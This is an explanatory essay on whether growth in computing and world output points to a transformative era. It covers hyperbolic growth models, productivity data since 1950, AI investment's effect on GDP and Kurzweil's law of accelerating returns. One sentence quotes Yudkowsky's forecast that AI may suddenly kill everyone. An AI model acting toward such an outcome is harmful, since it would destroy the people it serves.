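# Recent growth in computing and economic output as evidence of a transformative era

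## What the claim says and how growth is measured

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, and computers have improved far faster than that since the 1950s. Several authors treat these two records as evidence that people now live in an exceptional period, one that may change growth rates and ways of life as much as farming or factory industry did. Such a period is a transformative era. People who defend the idea usually assert three things together:

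- Growth today is far faster than in most of history.
- Growth cannot continue at this pace for very long.
- Growth may rise further, because of artificial intelligence (AI).

Holden Karnofsky's essay *This Can't Go On* argues for all of these propositions. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving, whose staff wrote much of this literature. Each proposition needs its own evidence, so a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others.

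The claim about history rests on estimates of past output. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) cites a series in which annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

The claim about limits does not depend on historical data. It follows from compound growth and the finite number of atoms within reach, and it would hold even if the economy had grown at 2% a year since the Stone Age. But "very long" here means long by the standards of civilisation. Karnofsky puts the limit about 8,000 years away, so the limit alone gives little reason to expect anything strange this century.

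Past accelerations show that growth rates can change, but the claim about AI is causal, so it also needs a reason why AI would change them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a brief one. Total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive work. Once AI does about as much of this work as humans do, the total must grow much faster than it does now. The paper predicts that technological progress will then speed up too, which is the step most open to dispute.

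Growth can be high without rising. Paul Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0. The early doublings took 1,000, 600, 200 and 100 years. The one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20, and the one after that had already taken more than 20 when he wrote. So growth is near its historical peak but has stopped accelerating. Christiano still bets that acceleration will resume. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* treats the halt as the end of the old pattern, though AI might undo it. Alexander credits most of his ideas to a conversation with Christiano, and the two differ mainly in outlook, with Alexander tying any return of acceleration to AI systems that can do research.

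### Output, productivity and compute

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Estimates for the distant past are rough. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) starts its series in 10,000 BCE at 1.6 billion 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times 400 dollars each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Its figure for 2019 is 73.6 trillion, also in 1990 dollars.

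GWP can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more. Growth in GWP per person measures only the second, but it includes growth in poorer countries that are adopting methods already in use elsewhere. This catch-up growth can be very fast, as it was in Japan and has been in China, but it ends when a country reaches the frontier. Economists therefore look separately at the frontier economy, meaning the country or countries with the highest technology and income, usually represented by the United States. Growth there has to come from something new. Davidson reports that frontier output per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up and perhaps some sign of slowing.

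Karnofsky also uses 2% for frontier growth, but he checked it against total US output rather than output per person. Total output grew 2.2% a year from 2010 to 2020, while the population grew about 0.7% a year, so output per person grew closer to 1.5% a year.

By the 1950s economists had noticed that more workers and more factories did not account for all the growth of the industrial era. Industrial countries got more out of the same labour and capital in 1950 than in 1870. Economists call this unexplained part total factor productivity. If growth in labour and capital alone would raise output by 2%, but output rises by 3%, total factor productivity has risen by about 1%. Economists use it as a measure of technology, although it also includes anything else they fail to measure.

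Compute is the amount of calculation a machine performs or can perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, compute appeals to forecasters because it is a concrete quantity that can stand in for the vaguer question of when AI will reach some level of ability. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, while total compute is measured in FLOP. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that a central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, with a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty. A machine of that speed would perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Because compute is an input, we can't infer a definite change in GWP from a thousandfold rise in compute until someone shows how much output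 the extra calculation yields.

### From growth rates to doubling times

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2, so T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). For small rates, T is approximately 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so a quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. This shortcut underestimates the doubling time at high rates. For 30% growth, it gives 2.3 years, while the true figure is 2.6.

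| Annual growth | Doubling time | Multiple after 100 years | Where the rate occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | 1.03 | World output, around 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | 1.35 | World output, around 1400 |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2 | US output per person since 1900 |
| 3% | 23 years | 19 | World output since 1900 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 83 million | Lower end of the range for "transformative AI" |
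| 30% | 2.6 years | 250 billion | Threshold for "explosive growth" |

After a century of 3% annual growth, output is more than two and a half times what it would be after a century of 2% growth. The last two rows are there for scale, since hardly anyone expects such rates to last a hundred years.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Most of the mathematics in this debate comes down to one equation, which Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes as

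dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy, dy/dt is the amount it adds per year, and s is a positive constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate:

growth rate = s·y^B

The exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the economy's size. An economy that is 1% larger has a growth rate about B percent higher. With B = 0.5, for example, a growth rate of 3% becomes 3.015%.

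When B = 0, the growth rate is always s, whatever the size. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. It doesn't require the parts of the system to interact, since if two separate populations each grow at 2%, their total does too. When B is above zero, the growth rate rises with size. The usual explanation is that a larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use an invention at once, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a plough.

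Any B above zero has a strange consequence. Solving the equation from a starting size y₀ gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The right-hand side falls linearly with time and reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). As y^(−B) approaches zero, y goes to infinity, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. With the same s and a starting size of 1, a smaller positive B makes the date later but still finite.

If B = 1, y starts at 1 and s = 0.005, growth begins at 0.5% a year and the solution is y = 1/(1 − t/200). The economy reaches 2 at year 100, 4 at year 150, 8 at year 175 and 16 at year 187.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the growth rate doubles each time, from 0.5% to 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. The doubling times, 100 + 50 + 25 + … years, add up to 200, so infinitely many doublings fit within 200 years. For other values of B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. Roodman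 fits B = 0.55 to world output, which makes that ratio about 68%.

Real output cannot be infinite, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes otherwise. These models can still be defended on the grounds that they may fit well for a long time and fail only before the date when they predict infinite output, much as exponential growth describes the spread of bacteria in a dish until the dish fills up. Roodman gives one reason for the failure: the equation treats innovation as an endless series of infinitely small steps that spread instantly, but real inventions take time to spread.

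Ord also shows that accelerating growth need not be hyperbolic. For example, the growth rate could rise with the logarithm of y, so that each doubling of y adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling multiplies it by a fixed factor. If y starts at 2 and the first doubling takes 100 years, the next three take about 58, 42 and 32 years. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time has no upper limit, and the first 1,023 take exactly 1,000 years. Such growth eventually exceeds every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Evidence that growth is accelerating therefore does not establish that it is hyperbolic, and any date for the infinity depends on the curve someone chose to fit.

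The same exponent appears in work on AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines when better algorithms would speed up the search for still better ones enough to keep progress accelerating. Its condition is that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency must, through all channels together, raise the pace of further gains by more than 1%. In the equation above, this means 1 + B must exceed 1, so B must be positive. But y here is algorithmic efficiency, so a positive B would not by itself show that B is positive for the world economy.

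### Why the starting year of a chart matters

On an ordinary chart, exponential and hyperbolic growth both look nearly flat and then rise steeply, so that shape proves very little. On a logarithmic scale, which spaces 1, 10 and 100 trillion dollars equally, exponential growth is a straight line whose steepness shows the growth rate. Hyperbolic growth curves upward because its growth rate keeps rising.

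Karnofsky charts world output twice on a logarithmic scale, using the same data. The chart that begins in 1950 is close to a straight line, which a reader would naturally extend. The chart that begins in 5000 BCE is almost flat for millennia and then turns sharply upward, because 3% growth makes a line about a hundred times steeper than 0.03% growth.

The short chart is more informative than Karnofsky suggests when he calls it a tiny slice and the long chart the whole story. Acceleration can be hard to see over a short period. In the first twenty years of the B = 1 example, growth rises only from 0.50% to 0.56%, which is too little to notice on a chart. In the twenty years after year 150, however, it rises from 2% to 3.3%, which is hard to miss. If world output were still on a hyperbola that ends this century, the chart from 1950 ought to bend visibly, and it doesn't. Roodman's own test supports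 this, since growth after 1990 has been slower and steadier than his fitted model implies.

Davidson's way of weighing the two records seems sensible. He relies more on the recent record for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gives the long record more weight the further ahead he looks.

### How much growth would count

In Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept underestimating how large a change this meant, so Muehlhauser wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* to correct them. He explained that the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller.

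Cotra quantified the definition by saying that transformative AI would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Davidson puts the corresponding growth rate at roughly 20 to 30% a year. Filan objected that defining transformative AI by its effects leaves open what the software would be or do. Cotra accepted this drawback because she wanted to focus on the size of the change and avoid arguments over whether a machine "can love."

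The term "explosive growth" refers only to the economy. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses it for gross world product (GWP) growth of 30% a year, compared with about 3% since 1900. His longer report uses it for any growth above 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) instead requires GWP to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Under this definition, a world economy that fell from 100 to 60 in a disaster and then recovered to 90 would not qualify, because it would still produce less than before the disaster despite growing 50%.

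*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) still uses this figure, in a scenario where growth reaches 30% a year from 2028. It also includes a modest scenario with growth of 2.19%. Over ten years, output would multiply by about 14 at the higher rate and by 1.24 at the lower one.

A transformation could also happen without growth reaching a given threshold. The same paper quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. On his forecast, GWP growth would never come near 30%.

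## World output and productivity since 1950

The world now produces about seventeen times as much as it did in 1950, but its output grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than in any decade since. The table splits average world growth, in percent a year, into population growth, frontier growth (with US output per person as a proxy), and a remainder, shown in the last column. Most of the remainder is catch-up growth, but it also reflects changes in countries' shares of world population, because average world income falls when population grows fastest in poor countries, even if nobody gets poorer.

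| Period | World output at end of period (1950 = 1) | World growth | Population | US output per person | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1960–70 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 1970–80 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| 1980–90 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.9 |
| 1990–2000 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| 2000–10 | 10 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 2010–19 | 14 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
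| 2019–26 | 17 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The output figures up to 2010 come from the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates, and later ones are based on annual growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The population figures come from the United Nations. All the figures are rounded, and any of them could be off by two or three tenths of a point.

World economic growth has fallen by about 2 percentage points since the 1960s, when population growth peaked. Slower population growth accounts for 1.1 points of the fall and slower growth in US output per person for 1.2, slightly offset by the remainder, which reflects other countries catching up with the United States. Catch-up growth was strongest after 2000, when China and India grew quickly, though the remainder for that decade also looks large because the financial crisis held back US growth. The remainder was negative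 in the 1980s, when debt crises hit Latin America, growth stalled in much of Africa and the Soviet bloc, and a growing share of the world's people lived in poor countries.

Maddison and the IMF value output by what it can buy locally, which gives China and India a large weight. The World Bank's usual series instead converts output at market exchange rates, which puts growth since 2000 closer to 3% than 4% and makes the decline in growth since the 1960s look steeper.

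The latest figures do not show world growth rising above its old range. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the IMF estimated in October that the world economy grew 3.5% in 2025 and would grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. It forecast 2.3% growth for the United States in both 2026 and 2027. It expected growth in emerging and developing economies to slow from 4.5% to 3.7% in 2026, mostly because of higher oil and gas prices, and then recover. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports that the IMF's managing director called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping world growth near 3%.

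### American productivity

Total output can rise simply because people work more hours, so output per hour, or labour productivity, is a better guide to the effect of technology. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics splits labour productivity growth into the contributions of total factor productivity, extra capital per hour of work, and a more skilled workforce. Capital's contribution is its share of costs multiplied by the growth in capital per hour. If capital makes up a third of costs, a 3% rise in capital per hour adds about 1% to output per hour.

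| Period | Output per hour, % a year | From extra capital | From total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Workforce skills add between 0.1 and 0.3 points in every period, so they explain little of the variation. Most of it comes from total factor productivity, which rose quickly for 25 years after the war and then did not rise between 1973 and 1981. Computers were spreading through offices during the slow years, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

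In the late 1990s, the effect of computing became visible in U.S. productivity statistics. Firms invested heavily in computing and communications equipment, and the contribution of additional capital to productivity growth nearly doubled. Total factor productivity also grew faster. Many observers concluded that computing and the internet had permanently raised growth. But productivity growth fell below its long-run average in 2006 and, apart from 2009 and 2010, stayed below it through 2018. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 65% of the slowdown to total factor productivity and 34% to weaker growth in capital per hour. It estimates the cumulative loss of output at $10.9 trillion, or $95,000 per worker, and says economists still cannot fully explain the slowdown. The deep recession of 2007 to 2009 was probably part of the cause, and falling research productivity may be another.

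Total factor productivity rose 1.7% a year in the best eight years of the computer era. It had risen just as fast from 1948 to 1960, and faster from 1960 to 1973. Computers improved enormously in each of these periods while productivity growth went up and down, so it is hard to infer economic change from the growth of computing.

US productivity growth has picked up again in the 2020s. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the bureau's preliminary figures, which show that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. So far, this has only returned growth to the bureau's average for 1948 to 2018, which was also 2.2%.

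It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from new technology and how much from new equipment. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that total factor productivity has risen much more slowly than labour productivity in recent years. It uses a model in which the economy switches between long spells of high and low productivity growth, and estimates the probability that a high spell is under way. With data to the end of 2025, that probability was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity.

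These numbers might be too low. When the economists reran the model using only data up to 1997, the results were similarly unclear, although a boom had already begun. Labour productivity was also growing faster than total factor productivity then. But that is only one precedent, and the economists chose it because it ended in a boom. From 1973 to 1981, extra capital also added a percentage point a year to labour productivity growth, but total factor productivity growth never picked up.

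### How much AI investment has added

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 range from almost all of it to almost none. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that growth in the first half of the year would have been 0.1% without data centres and information processing technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). Gizmodo cites his figure of 92% of growth and an estimate of 39% for the third quarter from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It also quotes Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, who put the contribution for the whole year at "basically zero".

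Much of the disagreement is about imports. Gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of GWP, counts what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. In ColoradoBiz, an economist at the St. Louis bank gives the example of a sofa that a shop buys from China for $500 and sells for $1,000. US GDP mostly records the $500 difference. If a company imports a server for $10,000 and installs it, investment and imports both rise by $10,000, so GDP doesn't change.

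*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, adds together spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusts the total for trade in computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the results for two quarters. In the last quarter of 2025, the spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth, but net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, net imports subtracted only 0.45, and AI investment contributed 0.73 points after that subtraction, about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth.

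The net figure is volatile because companies import equipment in bursts. Menzie Chinn found in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and chips subtracted. He left out data centre construction, which is mostly domestic, so the true contribution was probably somewhat above zero. Gross figures, which don't subtract imports, are much steadier. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, credits technology investment with 50.2% of the growth in US output over the year to the second quarter of 2026, and with an average of 46.6% over four quarters.

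Furman and Hatzius are mostly answering different questions. Furman's figure measures how much of the growth in spending came from technology. The net figures measure how much American production that spending led to, which appears to have been positive but modest, and near zero in some quarters. Neither kind of figure shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI, since some of the builders, electricity and money would have gone into something else.

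The imports themselves do not hold the economy back either. GDP calculations subtract them only to cancel equipment that the investment figure already includes. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports an estimate that they took about 1.5 points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and mistakenly concludes that AI investment is restraining growth. The 1.5 points mean little until the investment is added back.

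The way data centres add to growth is a further reason not to treat any of this as the start of a growth explosion. Building a data centre counts as output, just as building a hotel would, but it also uses hours of labour, so output per hour doesn't necessarily rise. Once the centre opens, its machines count as capital and can raise output per hour as other equipment does, even if total factor productivity doesn't rise. Spending adds to growth only while it is rising, so if companies kept data-centre spending at its present high level for ten years, its direct contribution to growth would drop to zero.

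Soto and colleagues found little sign in the aggregate figures by mid-2026 that using AI had made firms more productive. Output per hour has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in construction or transport, but this pattern predates the use of AI and has been fairly consistent over time. One likely reason that gains found in experiments barely appear in the aggregate figures is that experiments measure single tasks. A programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make the firm 10% more productive if testing or sales is the bottleneck. Surveys also suggest that many firms that say they use AI use it only lightly.

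Larger gains could still come later. With earlier widely used technologies, measured productivity lagged investment by years, partly because firms first had to reorganise around them. Firms may also have to keep investing for a long time. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) describe the boom as one in which each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, but a firm benefits only if it keeps buying.

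### The Great Acceleration

Some of the best-known evidence that 1950 began a new era comes from environmental science. In *The Trajectory of the Anthropocene* (2015), Will Steffen and colleagues published 24 graphs covering 1750 to 2010, updating a set from 2004. They called the pattern in the graphs the Great Acceleration.

Twelve of the graphs cover human activity: population, real GDP, foreign direct investment, urban population, energy use, fertiliser consumption, large dams, water use, paper production, transport, telecommunications and international tourism. The other twelve cover the state of the planet: carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide in the air, ozone loss, surface temperature, ocean acidity, fish catches, shrimp farming, nitrogen reaching the coasts, tropical forest loss, farmed land and the decline of species on land.

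The researchers had expected human influence to grow steadily from the start of the Industrial Revolution, but they were struck by how sharply most of the curves turned up around 1950. They also saw clear evidence that human activity had moved the planet out of the range of conditions it had kept to for the previous 11,700 years, but only for the period after about 1950. They therefore proposed the mid-twentieth century as the start of the Anthropocene, a geological epoch in which humans are a main influence on the Earth.

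World output did grow faster after 1950, though a sharp bend on an ordinary chart is weak evidence of this by itself. On Maddison's estimates, output grew 1.8% a year from 1913 to 1950, a period with two world wars and the Depression, and 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973. The number of graphs is weaker evidence. As people get richer they burn more fuel, make more paper and take more holidays, so the 24 curves largely reflect the same economic growth.

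Several Great Acceleration trends have since flattened. The world's catch of wild fish has hardly changed since the 1990s, and paper production has been roughly level since about 2010. Foreign direct investment has never stayed above its 2007 level for long. Countries build fewer large dams than they did in the 1970s, and the ozone layer stopped thinning after governments banned the chemicals responsible. Energy use is still rising, but by a much smaller percentage each year than in the 1960s. The geographer Danny Dorling collected many such cases in *Slowdown* (2020) and argued that the Great Acceleration is over, with temperature as the main exception.

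Carbon dioxide, temperature and ocean acidity are still rising, and carbon dioxide rises by more each year than it did fifty years ago. But these measures depend on accumulated emissions, and carbon dioxide builds up as long as people emit more than the land and oceans absorb, even if economic growth has stopped accelerating. So while the increases are good evidence that people are changing the planet on an unusual scale, they are poor evidence that growth is still accelerating.

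### Is peak growth already past?

A reader's comment on *Hyperbolic growth* uses the record since 1950 to argue against a future growth explosion. By the time of the comment, the world economy had doubled three times since 1965, while annual growth had fallen from about 6% to about 3.5%. The reader argues that the economy had never before doubled three times without its underlying growth rate rising, and finds the same pattern over the four doublings since 1955. If a larger economy used to grow faster and no longer does, the highest growth rates in history may already be behind us.

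In the hyperbolic model, with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, three doublings of output should multiply the growth rate by about 3.1. World output grew 5% a year in the 1960s, so by this model it should be growing at about 16% now.

That comparison is a little unfair, because growth in the 1960s was already well above Roodman's curve. On a hyperbola, the growth rate at any moment equals 1/(B × years left until infinity). Davidson reports that the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047, which implies growth of about 2.2% in 1965 and 8.7% in 2026. Actual growth was more than double the implied rate in 1965 and is about a third of it in 2026. Part of the decline since the 1960s was therefore the end of an unusually good period, in which Europe and Japan rebuilt and adopted American methods. But growth then stayed flat while the rate implied by the curve rose, which led to the shortfall after 1990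 seen in Roodman's own test.

The size of the decline depends on which estimates are used. On Maddison's figures, growth in the 1960s averaged 5% rather than 6%, so it has fallen by about 40% rather than half. The claim that this has never happened before is harder to check, since ancient estimates are rough and centuries apart. Christiano thinks the same history shows that slow spells are common, and that rapid acceleration made up only about half of it, measured in doublings.

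Most economists do not expect growth rates to start rising again. In a survey that Davidson describes, experts forecast on average that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that the rate would stay below 5%. As population growth fades, 2.1% per person would eventually mean slower total growth than today's. However, the organisers showed respondents growth data only for 1900 to 2000 and did not ask them about AI or any other possible cause of acceleration.

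World economic growth peaked in the 1960s, and the decline since then seems too long to be just a bad decade or two. A forecast that growth will stay below that peak is only as reliable as the assumption that the causes of the decline will persist. The clearest cause is slower population growth, which would matter much less if machines could do the work of additional people.

### The value of digital goods

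Growth may only seem to have slowed, because the statistics miss much of what people now enjoy. Christiano's figures came from the economist Brad DeLong, who also published a series with an added allowance for new kinds of goods. Christiano left the allowance out so that he could compare the present with the distant past, and he noted in his answer to the reader that this makes recent growth look slower.

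GDP does not directly measure how much people value free digital services. A search engine, for example, adds to GDP mainly through the advertising it sells. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for online maps and $322 for social media.

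These are huge sums for free things, but they aren't additions to growth. People would also demand huge sums to give up running water or antibiotics, and the statistics of earlier decades left out most of that value too. For growth to be higher than the statistics show, the missing part has to be larger now than it used to be. Brynjolfsson and other colleagues later estimated that including the benefits of Facebook in an expanded measure of GDP would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth.

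In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson tested whether the slowdown after 2005 appeared only because official statistics missed the benefits of digital technology. He calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, the United States would have produced about $3 trillion a year more by 2015. The estimates he found of the internet's unmeasured benefits fell far short of that. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and those that used digital technology heavily had not slowed more than the rest. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) corrected the official prices of computers and software and found a slightly larger slowdown, because the errors had been larger in the boom years before it.

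Official figures probably understate growth. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion et al., 2019) estimates that US statistics miss about half a percentage point of growth a year when new products replace old ones. But it finds an error of similar size in the 1980s, so mismeasurement explains little of the change in growth since then. If world output had kept growing at the 5% rate of the 1960s, it would now be about fifteen times its 1970 level, compared with six and a half times in the official figures. For mismeasurement to explain that difference, unmeasured goods would have to be worth more than everything the statistics now count.

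## The falling cost of computation and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Computing has improved faster than any other technology on record. Nordhaus's decade-by-decade estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) imply that the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of roughly 300 billion between 1950 and 2006. US output per hour grew by a factor of about 3.5 over the same period. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil treated computing as one case of a general law that all technological progress keeps speeding up. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress.

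### Comparing a clerk with a microchip

To compare very different machines, Nordhaus set the speed of a person calculating by hand at one. That person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. For early calculators, he mainly used the time they took to add, and if a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed its operator multiplied by repeated addition. For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, he used a formula that combines calculation time, memory, word length and the time taken to move data in and out. For later machines, he used scores on standard tests, which include tasks such as compressing files and playing chess. He then linked these measures into one series.

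Errors could build up along such a chain, so he checked its far end directly. A colleague had an ordinary Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this test, compared with 410 billion times in the linked series.

To calculate costs, he spread the price of each machine over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs. The table converts his results from logarithmic rates to ordinary percentages.

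| Period | Fall in the cost of a calculation, % a year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6 | over 100 years |
| 1945–55 | 36 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 35 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 30 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 19 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 52 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46 | 1.1 years |

Estimates of computing costs before 1945 are poor, and some differ by a factor of three, but there was clearly little progress before the war. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion took 75 seconds on average to add columns of numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. After 1945 costs fell quickly in every decade, though the decline slowed for thirty years before speeding up again, and Nordhaus could not explain why.

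### Moore's law and the end of faster clocks

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year. Ten years later he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. This trend, known as Moore's law, concerns the number of components on a chip, which is only one influence on the cost of a calculation. That cost had already been falling fast for twenty years by 1965.

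Smaller transistors switch faster and use less power, so until around 2004 engineers could fit twice as many into the same area and run them faster without making the chip hotter. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, then broke down, and growth in clock speeds (the number of basic steps a processor takes each second) slowed sharply soon afterwards. A good desktop processor ran at about 3 billion steps a second in 2005, and most now run at between 4 and 6 billion.

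As transistors kept shrinking, more fit on each chip, and manufacturers used them to put several processors on one chip. This helps only when a job can be split into parts that run at the same time. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured the effect with tests used mainly on high-end servers. The time needed to finish a single task improved more slowly after 2005, but the number of tasks a machine could finish in a given time kept rising at its earlier rate until about 2015. They conclude that the cost of computation is still falling rapidly, though more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

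AI suits the newer chips because most of its work consists of multiplications that can run at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The analysis behind this figure, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, covers only three years, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures also come from manufacturers' specifications, which real workloads rarely reach. Still, growth was similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 chip offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an increase of roughly 49% a year.

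A 49% annual gain in computation per dollar means costs fall by 33% a year. That is about the pace of 1955 to 1975, and much slower than the pace from 1985 to 2006. So computing is still improving exponentially, but the rate of improvement is no higher than it was sixty years ago.

### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, so better computers lead to faster improvement. In his simplest model, computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (W), and the amount added to W each year is proportional to V, so both grow exponentially.

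He adds a second loop through money. As computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it and spend more on it. If N is total spending, then

dW/dt = c·N·V

where c is a constant. Because V is proportional to W, the growth rate of W is proportional to N, so if N grows exponentially, the growth rate does too. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The solution he prints contains a slip, since the growth rate in it rises only in a straight line, but the equation does give the result he wants.) Growth of this kind accelerates without ever reaching infinity at a finite date, so it isn't hyperbolic. His "Singularity" is a time when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow.

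Kurzweil argues that computing can keep improving even though every technology reaches its limits. In his account, each method of computing follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off, and people switch to another method when one nears its limit. By 2001 computing had already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

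Finally, he extends the pattern from computing to technology in general, and estimates that its overall rate of progress doubles every decade. The 20,000 years follow from this if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. Measured at the rate of 2000, the first decade of the century then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and all ten together 20,460. The same method gives his claim that a century of progress would take only 25 years (20 + 40 + half of 80). If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total for the century is nearer 15,000 years.

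That difference matters little compared with the assumed doubling time. If the rate of progress doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, the century would see roughly 900 years' worth of progress. Kurzweil has no direct measure of progress that could show which doubling time is right.

Kurzweil's evidence for computing is better, but it doesn't fit his theory as well as he thought. He plotted 49 well-known machines and found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. His smooth curve hides most of the variation that Nordhaus found using about five times as many machines. Nordhaus found almost no progress before 1945, then a sudden jump, then a long slowdown, followed by fast progress in the years before Kurzweil's essay.

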